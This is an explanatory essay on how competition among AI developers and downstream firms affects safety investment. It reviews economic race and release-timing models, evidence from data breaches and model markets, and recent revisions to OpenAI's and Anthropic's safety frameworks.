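*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) contains the model from which many later ones start. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

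Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has, and each win is worth *se* more than a loss. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

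*s* = *μ* / *en*,

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so it cuts more corners. A lone team would take every precaution, because in this model precautions cost nothing except speed.

The next table applies the formulas with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
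|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when all the teams know their ranking. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, because if it took more, the second team would drop its own precautions and overtake it. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no care, whereas a team that knows nothing about the ranking has no reason to think the race is close.

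Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and when many teams compete, the winner is rarely a weak one. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that fewer teams are safer in most situations, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge.

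The teams in this model have no customers and no legal liability, and they choose once. A developer that sells a product can also release it, learn from what happens and withdraw it.

### One developer: release now or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use a two-period model to study when a developer releases its product. They begin with a developer that has no rivals and whose technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a disaster, after which the developer pays damages of *L* and withdraws it. The developer can release the product immediately or spend the first period on beta tests, which detect an unsafe product with probability β and never reject a safe one.

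If the tests are perfect, the second period turns out the same either way. The developer then releases immediately whenever the first period pays on average, meaning that (1 − λ) is greater than λ*L*, or

λ < 1 / (1 + *L*).

With damages of 10, it releases without testing if the chance of an unsafe product is below 9.1%.

Society has more at stake. Consumers gain *C* in each period from a safe product, and an unsafe one does total harm of *D*, of which the developer pays only *L*. Immediate release is best for society if λ is below (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + *D*). The two thresholds are equal when *D*/*L* = 1 + *C*, which also means that

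(*D* − *L*) / *L* = *C* / 1.

The left side is the harm the developer doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for. The right side is the benefit it doesn't collect, divided by its profit. If harm is 100 and liability is 10, the unpaid harm is nine times the liability. The developer's incentives match society's if consumers gain nine times its profit, because society's potential gain and loss are then each ten times the developer's.

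| Consumer surplus, as a multiple of profit | Society wants tests if the risk is above | The developer tests if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 19 | 16.7% | 9.1% |

The condition also holds for imperfect tests. It implies that liability should be *D*/(1 + *C*), which is less than the full harm. A developer that paid for all the harm but collected only a tenth of the benefit would wait too long to release.

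For large-scale harm, the developer is likely to bear a smaller share of the harm than it receives of the benefits. If a disaster did harm of 10,000 and the developer could pay only 10 before going bankrupt, its incentives would be right only if consumers gained 999 times its profit. If they gained less, even a developer with no rivals would release too early.

### Two developers: too early or too late

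Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. If both products are on sale, the firms share profits and damages equally. But a firm that releases alone in the first period and proves safe keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives. This first-mover advantage could come from user data that improves the model, from using the firm's own AI to build the next version, or from customers who don't want to switch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping.

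The two firms' risks may also be correlated, since developers use similar methods. If the correlation is perfect, either both products are safe or neither is.

Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of competition by comparing the competitive outcome with the joint-profit benchmark, the choices that would maximise the firms' combined profit. The comparison matters mainly when immediate release loses money on average in the first period. Otherwise the firms release at once whether they compete or cooperate.

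In this example, the market is worth $1 billion in each period, damages are also $1 billion and tests are perfect. The technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and a first mover keeps 80% of the market.

| First-period choices | Expected profit, perfectly correlated risks | Expected profit, independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $225m each | $349m each |
| Both release | $175m each | $299m each |
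| One releases, one waits | $260m and $90m | $310m and $288m |

With perfectly correlated risks, a firm earns more by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. It earns $260 million instead of $225 million if the rival waits, and $175 million instead of $90 million if the rival releases. Both firms therefore release, and each earns $50 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

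With independent risks, a firm prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or releasing. Both firms may therefore wait or both may release, and a rumour might determine which. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome, in which both release, to the fear of missing out (FOMO). If the first mover kept only 70% of the market, both firms would wait whatever they expected of each other.

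Correlated risks encourage racing because a head start is valuable only if both products are safe. If the rival's product fails, the developer has no competitor to get ahead of. Both products are safe 45% of the time when their risks are perfectly correlated, but only 20% of the time when the risks are independent. Similar technology therefore makes simultaneous failure more likely and gives each developer more reason to release before it has finished testing.

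Competition can also delay a release that would benefit both firms. Suppose the tests catch only 80% of unsafe products, the technology has a 59% chance of being unsafe, a first mover keeps only 60% of the market, and the two firms' risks are perfectly correlated. If both firms release, each earns $115 million, compared with about $99 million if both wait. But a firm that releases alone earns $66 million, while its rival earns $164 million by watching what happens and following only if the product is safe.

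Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases. Together they earn $198 million, but they could have earned $230 million if either had released first. Each firm wants the result of the experiment but wants the other to pay for it.

The outcome depends on the chance that the technology is unsafe. When damages equal one period's profit and the first mover keeps 80% of the market, both firms release immediately if that chance is below 50% and wait if it is above about 73%, as they would if they cooperated. Between 50% and about 62%, a race to the bottom can occur, and between about 62% and 73%, there can be too little early release. Which distortion appears at a given risk also depends on the quality of the tests and the correlation. These ranges exclude races caused only by FOMO.

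The percentages are high because damages in the example are low. If damages were ten times a period's profit, early release would stop being profitable on average at a 9% risk rather than 50%. Only the fear of paying for a disaster restrains the firms as the risk rises, so the pattern is little reassurance where they would pay almost nothing.

"Too little" release here means too little for the two firms' profits. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is large, welfare is highest if neither firm releases in the first period, so the firms' reluctance to go first would protect the public. The exception is when benefits in the second period count for considerably more than those in the first.

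These results assume that withdrawing an unsafe product ends the harm, so they suit everyday failures better than large-scale ones.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited money and computing power between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

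In this model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Firms expect to gain from AGI as long as their number stays below a critical level; above that level, they expect to lose from it but keep racing anyway.

Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, why it can be rational for a firm to keep racing despite an expected loss. A catastrophe hurts the firm whether or not it has stayed in the race, so quitting gives up the chance of the prize and leaves most of the danger in place.

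A toy model, much simpler than theirs, shows how these results can arise together. Each of *n* firms has resources *R* and spends a share *u* of them on speed. Total spending on speed determines how soon AGI arrives, and a firm's part of that total is its chance of winning. The winner causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the share it spent on speed. A safe winner gains $100 billion, while a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever caused it. If firms discount the future at rate *r*, none can gain by changing its own share when

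1 − 4*u* = *A*[(1 − *u*)/*n* − *u*], where *A* = *nuR* / (*r* + *nuR*).

The expression in square brackets is each firm's average gain when AGI arrives, in units of $100 billion. *A* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with resources, because more resources make AGI arrive sooner.

With *r* set to 1, a single firm with 10 units of resources accepts a 14% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 22% if two firms divide the same 10 units, and to 27% if five do. In the next table, each firm's resources stay fixed as firms are added.

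| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, 1 unit each | Chance of catastrophe, 10 units each | Average gain per firm from AGI, 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | $14bn |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | $0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −$12bn |

The critical number in this example is three. It would be four if each firm's loss from a catastrophe were only half the value of the prize.

With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so they spend partly to get it sooner. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, which lets the firms put a larger share into safety. With five firms, each expects AGI to leave it worse off, so each holds back slightly to delay it. Extra resources make AGI arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so each has less reason to hold back.

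Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same kind of reversal. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. If the model is right, restricting access to AI chips could therefore make a two-firm race more dangerous and a ten-firm race safer. Policymakers would have trouble applying this result because nobody knows the critical number for the actual industry. It depends on how executives weigh a prize against a disaster that nobody has experienced.

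### The number of rivals and how close they are

The number of firms is only a rough measure of competitive pressure. A better one is how much a firm's chance of winning rises when it alone invests a little more. If one developer is far ahead, no developer can change the result much, so none gains much by cutting corners. The pressure is greatest when developers are level and extra effort could decide the winner.

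In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows the ranking, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead has a safety level of 0.8 whether it has one rival or ten. Extra teams lower the leader's safety level only because they tend to shrink its lead. With capabilities between 0 and 2, the average lead is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

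An HHI based on users can't measure the competitive pressure on the leading developers. A merger between two developers that are years behind would raise the HHI without relieving that pressure, and an entrant that caught up with the leaders would add pressure long before it had many customers.

Firms that are level feel pressure to move faster only if one of them can pull ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings on AI capabilities immediately. The laboratories would stay exactly level because none could gain a lead, so they would slow to the pace that maximises their joint payoff. Actual open releases come late and omit some of the research, and foreign rivals can use them too, as Gan acknowledges.

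Economists also disagree about the effect of adding more rivals when there are already two. A year before the AGI paper, its co-author Polborn (2025) reached a different result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it exceeds an unknown threshold. The danger arises because there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. A plausible reason is that each player's chance of winning the prize shrinks as others join, while a disaster would harm it just as much as before.

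Gan finds that each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, if the industry's total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on that number. If each laboratory adds its own separate danger, each may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in Gan's numerical cases. The models therefore fairly consistently support the claim that going from one developer to two adds danger, at least when winning matters more than learning from a rival, but they give much weaker support for the claim that five developers are worse than three.

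### Does safety slow release?

In all these models, developers must give up speed to gain safety, but that trade-off disappears when safety work also makes a product better. A coding assistant that doesn't delete files is safer and easier to sell, so a developer has a commercial reason to improve it even in a close race. The models therefore apply to precautions that don't help a developer compete. There may be few such precautions against everyday failures. Testing whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon is a clearer example, because most customers would never notice if a developer skipped it.

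Slower development doesn't automatically reduce risk either. Gan models a "takeoff" period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

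The delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime and makes each later stage less dangerous. But if simply having a powerful model is risky and safety research makes no progress, going slower only adds months of risk. The large benefit in Gan's scenario depends on an assumed rate of learning, and the 75% figure comes from another group's worked example, not from measurement.

### Does everyone share the harm?

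In Choi and colleagues' model, when a rival's product causes a disaster, the rival leaves the market and a firm with a safe product gets all the customers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe ruins everyone. The first assumption fits ordinary product failures better, although a bad enough accident could frighten customers away from all AI companies or lead governments to restrict them.

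*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared catastrophe would not make rival developers slow down. If a firm faces a 20% chance of losing $100 billion whether it releases first or second, the expected value of both options falls by $20 billion, so the risk doesn't affect which one the firm prefers. A catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change the firm's preference either, because it would still lower both values equally.

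The argument works only if the firm's own choice has no effect on the total risk. If waiting would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 18%, it would reduce the firm's expected loss by $2 billion, and by more if the catastrophe were larger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which is about countries rather than companies, finds that self-interest can favour a pause when the risk is high enough and leaders consider a catastrophe worse than losing the race.

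A firm that counts only its own losses will still go too fast. Gan tries to separate this problem from the contest for the prize. The contest explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%. Both figures are averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, because the order changes the result. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make laboratories spend half their computing power on research, so the results describe a scenario and don't measure real companies' motives.

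If slowing down is worthwhile only when rivals do it too, each firm's decision depends heavily on what it can see of its rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. A firm whose rival is not advancing would continue as long as another month raised its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster in that month. It would continue if the gain were 3% and the risk 2%, for example, and stop once the risk exceeded the gain.

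When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past the stopping point this rule sets. If firms learn this only after a long enough delay, both may race until a disaster happens. A shorter delay again limits how far they race, but each firm still has some reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may overshoot by roughly the length of the delay.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different information. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to hurry, while knowing that the rival has stopped gives the leader a reason to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that both firms race until a disaster occurs if each thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop.

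### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

The case for concentration assumes that a developer with a comfortable lead would use some of it to work on safety. Armstrong and colleagues build this assumption into their model by giving a lead no other use. A real developer could also use the time to improve its product or extend its lead. If better models help a company build their successors, as Korinek and Vipra suggest, extending the lead may be more tempting.

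*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) seeks to explain the leader's behaviour using a model of two firms, in which the danger grows as AI capabilities move further beyond what safety research can handle. Under one strategy, called pacing, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance past the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. But the same firms can also settle into always racing at full speed, even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

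The leader in the pacing strategy still goes past the safe level before it pauses. Similarly, a firm without rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps developing until the risk to its own future profits outweighs the gain. Because it counts only its own losses, it could go far beyond what the public would accept.

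## Companies that build on AI models: does competition among them raise safety?

Many people use AI through a company that didn't develop the model. A travel agency, for instance, may pay a provider such as OpenAI for access to a language model and build its own booking assistant on it. If the assistant wrongly promises a refund, the agency bears at least part of the cost, so it has a direct reason to prevent such errors. Competition may strengthen that reason, because an agency with fewer costly errors can take customers from its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models when competition has this effect.

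### One provider and its competing customers

The model has one provider and at least two identical downstream firms that compete with each other. They make their decisions in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer, for example by collecting data for extra safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
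3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its spending knowing how fees, training and sales will respond. Accidents matter because they raise the cost of each sale, *c*:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The model's safety before any extra training counts as *n* = 1, so *b* is the avoidable cost of errors at that point. The exponent β sets how quickly training reduces errors. Tsoy takes the formula's shape from scaling laws, which relate a model's error rate to the amount of its training data. If *a* is 0.32, *b* is 0.08 and β is 0.5, the cost is 0.40 at *n* = 1, 0.36 at *n* = 4 and 0.34 at *n* = 16, so each fourfold increase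 in data halves the avoidable cost.

The provider's general data are less useful for a particular product than the firm's own. In the model, *N* of the provider's examples are worth only *N*^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 general examples are worth 100 from the travel agency's own conversations. But the provider's examples help all its customers.

The model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency would pay nothing if someone used the same underlying AI model to help build a biological weapon, so that harm would hardly affect *c*. The results below are therefore not evidence that competition protects against large-scale harm. Tsoy's model also leaves out the pressure to release early, because its firms don't choose a release date.

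### Taking customers from a rival

With two firms, each firm's profit per unit of market size is *q*², where

*q* = (2 − γ − 2*c* + γ*c*′) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ)].

Here *c* is the firm's own cost per sale, including what it pays to use the model, and *c*′ is its rival's. Substitutability, γ, runs from near 0 for unrelated products to near 1 for almost identical ones.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and both firms have costs of 0.40, so each earns 0.0576. If one firm cuts its cost to 0.36 by operating more safely, its profit rises by 0.0107 and its rival's falls by 0.0025. The firm would pay up to 0.0107 for the training that made this possible. Two firms maximising their combined profit would pay only up to 0.0082, because they would subtract the rival's loss.

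The next table shows what happens if the training costs 0.009 and the market size is $1 billion.

| Who pays for the training | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $57.6m | $57.6m |
| Only the first firm | $59.3m | $55.1m |
| Both | $56.5m | $56.5m |

Each firm earns more by paying for the extra training, whatever the other does, so both pay and each ends up with $1.1 million less than if neither had. Their customers gain about $12 million from lower prices and higher sales, so the training leaves firms and customers better off overall.

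This comparison holds the number of firms fixed. Adding firms has a different effect because each firm then sells less, so it saves less by lowering its cost per sale. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas with γ at 0.5 and β at 1, and assumes that the firms still add some training of their own. It sets the safety data behind each product to 100 when two firms compete.

| Number of firms | Firms compete | Firms maximise joint profit | Best for firms and customers together |
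|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 | 102 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Competing firms always train more than they would if they maximised joint profit. But each product gets a third less safety data with ten firms than with two. Tsoy considers only markets with at least two firms, though the same formula gives 108 for a single firm. Safety is therefore higher when firms compete than when the same firms agree to maximise joint profit, but it is also higher in more concentrated markets.

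In Jo's browser model, too, each product gets worse as firms are added beyond two, but the monopolist spends nothing on security. The models differ because errors here cost a downstream firm money even if no customer can leave. With ten firms, competition leads to slightly more training than is best for firms and customers, but that benchmark omits accident harm that the firms don't pay for.

### Why the provider may do too little

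In the basic model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It gains from safety only through higher fees, which it can charge because a safer model is worth more to its customers. Bargaining leaves part of that added value with the customers.

Suppose the provider could spend $12 million on training that would save each of five customers $4 million. The total saving is $20 million, but if the provider can collect only half of it in fees, it loses $2 million on the training. The five firms would gain by jointly paying for the training, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

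If ρ is 0.5, the provider collects half of the gain through a flat subscription, and the firms still add training themselves, then the provider gathers only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. It gathers even less if it charges by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. A token fee raises a firm's cost per sale and weakens it against rivals, so the firm loses more than the provider receives.

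The provider can invest either too little or too much in safety to maximise joint profit. When it supplies all the safety training, its customers pay partly for an advantage over rivals, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With ten firms and γ at 0.5, the provider would invest too much if it collected more than a quarter of each firm's gain through subscriptions.

Even when the provider does too little, the final product may be no less safe. As long as the firms building on its model add training, they aim for the same total whatever the provider does, so extra work by the provider saves them money without improving the product. Final safety suffers only if the provider would otherwise have exceeded that total. This fairly optimistic result depends on every firm being able to buy more safety training at a steady price, and a small travel agency, for example, may have neither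 the data nor the staff.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

The model also gives predictions about regulation.

| Measure | Effect on the final product's safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for downstream firms | None if products already meet it; otherwise safety rises to the minimum | Firms may stop using AI if it is too strict |
| Minimum standard for the provider | Rises only if the minimum exceeds what the firms would reach anyway | The provider may leave the market |
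| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if the money goes to firms that still add training, or to the provider if they don't | Costs public money |

A subsidy to the provider could also make up for the firms' failure to pay for training jointly, and Tsoy suggests funding part of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. The predictions about standards assume perfect enforcement, which seems optimistic because FedRAMP's reviewers struggled to get adequate documentation from Microsoft.

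An extension makes the provider liable for some accidents. If a regulator only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety doesn't change. Rewriting the contracts that now leave most losses with customers might therefore do little by itself. The result holds only if the provider and each firm agree on safety training as well as the fee. New liability, on top of what the firms already owe, makes each accident more expensive, which encourages training, but also reduces sales, which discourages it. Training is more likely to increase if it can prevent most of the accidents.

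### How a weak standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) are less optimistic about standards, and argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that weak ones can backfire. In their basic model, a provider brings a product to some level of safety, and one downstream firm can then raise it further. Revenue is proportional to final safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The next table applies their formulas to an equal revenue split.

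| Rule | Safety when the provider finishes | Final safety | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a standard, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to the safety level of whatever it receives. If the provider does less, the final product is less safe and brings in less revenue, so the provider has a reason to make an effort. A standard of 0.38 for the downstream firm alone largely removes that reason, because the provider can do nothing and still count on the downstream firm to reach 0.38. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no standard, and the weakest standards in that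 range reduce safety the most.

In their own worked example, Laufer and colleagues set a safety standard of 0.49 and let the parties renegotiate how they share the revenue. Safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. They also prove that, with this type of cost, at least one weak standard backfires whenever both parties receive part of the revenue. In a separate example with three downstream firms in different fields, regulating only those firms lowers safety in two of the fields.

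In the table, setting standards for both parties doubles safety and raises both parties' profits. Each party's safety work benefits the other, but neither takes that into account when it acts alone. The standards commit both to do more, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of direct competition and detailed bargaining. The costs seem especially important. Tsoy's firms can buy more safety at a constant price, so they already make up for whatever the provider leaves undone, and a weak standard changes nothing. In the earlier model, each further improvement costs more than the last, so a poor AI model from the provider leads to a poor final product.

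The risk of backfiring therefore depends on what downstream firms can fix cheaply. A travel agency can probably teach an assistant its cancellation policy, but would have more trouble fixing the assistant's general tendency to invent facts.

### More than one provider

Both basic models have a single provider, while the real market has several. In an appendix, Tsoy adds competition by letting a firm threaten to switch providers during bargaining. This lowers fees, but Tsoy concludes that investment in safety stays the same. Switching has to be costly in this version because otherwise price competition would leave providers with no profit.

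The conclusion seems to overlook that, under the model's own formulas, a provider has more reason to invest when it serves more firms, because it can spread the fixed cost of safety work over more customers. If two providers divide ten customers equally, each can charge only five of them for the same work. If the firms still add training and ρ is 0.5, each provider would gather only a quarter as much data as a sole provider serving all ten. The firms would make up the difference in that case, but final safety would fall if the provider had been doing all the training.

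Open-weight models also give firms a better alternative, which pushes fees down. But according to the appendix, a firm that actually uses one generally has a less safe product, because no provider does extra safety training for the firm.

### Data breaches in other industries

In these economic models, downstream firms invest in safety because it is profitable. Studies of data breaches offer a rough test of whether competition makes real companies more careful.

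*The Impact of Competitive Threats from the Product Market on Data Breaches* (Cao, Cheng and Liao, 2023) examined breaches from 2005 to 2018 and found that companies under greater competitive threat were more likely to suffer one. Companies with a chief information or technology officer were also more likely to suffer a breach. Companies with more data to steal may be more likely to hire such an officer, and the officer may notice breaches that other companies miss. Similar problems could affect the result for competition, which is a reason for some caution.

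*Customer data privacy & security as a firm strategy* (Avramidis, Panagopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that companies respond to stronger competition by making privacy and security part of their strategy. How strongly they responded depended on how heavily they advertised. The study used a shift-share instrument, which typically combines each company's exposure to different markets with changes that affect those markets as a whole. This helps rule out the possibility that a company's privacy strategy caused the change in competition. The strategy could reduce revenue but also lower the risk of lawsuits.

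The abstracts of these two studies give no effect sizes, so they don't show which effect matters more. Both findings can be true, because one study measured breaches and the other measured strategy. A company under pressure may promote its privacy policy while cutting back on protection that customers can't see.

An older study of hospitals supports that explanation. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, compared about 200 breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 with the concentration of 381 local markets. After allowing for hospital beds, population, income and how long state disclosure laws had been in force, they found that markets with an HHI 0.01 higher had about 5% fewer breaches. By that estimate, a market with four equal-sized hospitals (HHI 0.25) would have roughly a quarter fewer breaches than one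 with five (HHI 0.20).

Part of this result may simply reflect the number of hospitals in each area. If every hospital were equally likely to have a breach, an area with four hospitals would have 20% fewer breaches than an area with five. Adjusting for the number of beds may not fully correct for this. Gaynor and colleagues also analysed individual hospitals and report that the direction of their result held across alternative models, so the direction is more credible than the size. The study compared different places rather than following markets over time, so other differences between those places could also explain the result.

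Their explanation is that patients can judge a hospital's rooms, and to some extent its treatment, much better than its data protection. Hospitals with rivals may therefore shift spending from data protection to what patients notice. If the same is true of AI, competition should do more to stop a booking assistant from giving wrong answers, which customers often discover, than to stop it from leaking their data unnoticed.

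### Do business buyers pay for reliability?

A provider can profit from a more reliable model only if the firms that buy access will pay for reliability. Much of the evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found heavy use of expensive models and concluded that many users will pay more for "quality, capabilities, or stability". It also describes companies with critical tasks as willing to pay high prices, while hobbyists look for cheap models. This is encouraging, but traffic data don't show why people bought a model, and a customer who pays for a more capable one may care little about its safety.

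*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models consistently accounted for less than 30% of use, according to a passage quoted by the blogger whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Buyers must therefore value something that intelligence scores miss. That could be reliability, but habit, customer support, and the effort and expense of switching could also explain their choice.

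The evidence on switching is mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at the same time. New models gained users quickly, and their adoption levelled off within weeks. But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, though a growing share use several. They think firms are trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models permanently. Customers who have already tested a second model could probably leave an unreliable provider more easily.

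Paying ten times as much for a model can be sensible if it makes fewer mistakes. For example, a company might handle a million questions a month and lose $50 on each serious error.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $2,000 | $200 |
| Serious errors | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Cost of errors | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $7,000 | $10,200 |

The expensive model saves the company $3,200 a month, but the company can't know this without knowing the error rates. In a test of 1,000 questions, both models would most likely make no serious errors. Even with 100,000 questions, the company could expect only about 10 errors from one model and 20 from the other, and chance could hide that difference. A large company could run such a test or learn from its own records, but a small one would probably have to rely on the provider's reputation.

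## What competing AI developers did with their safety commitments and budgets

An AI developer's reputation for care depends partly on its promises. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. The frameworks deal mainly with large-scale harm, which customers are least likely to reward a developer for trying to prevent.

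Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, when GPT-4 still had a clear lead, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. Competition at the frontier has since become much closer, and all three companies have revised their frameworks to give more weight to what their rivals do.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and to have them during development as well if the model has "Critical" capability.

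Under the April 2025 version, if another leading developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

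OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose a rival's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%. If OpenAI then released a similar model, the chance might stay at 5% with strong safeguards and rise to 5.2% with weaker ones. The strong safeguards would reduce sales and prevent fairly little harm. But if five companies each reasoned this way and added 0.2 percentage points, they could raise the chance by one percentage point in total.

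Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception. The exception requires OpenAI to stay above the rival's safety level, which prevents a race all the way to the bottom. But it ties OpenAI's standard to the least careful developer with a comparable model, so the number of developers matters. If each rival has an independent 10% chance in a given year of making a release that triggers the exception, the chance of at least one such release is 10% with one rival, 27% with three and 61% with nine.

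### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits the commitment. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stronger protections for future models, such as security against state-backed thieves, are now only recommendations.

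Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available. The company also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. These problems could have led to a revision even without close competitors.

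The promise had also been weaker than it looked, because earlier versions contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to reach one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

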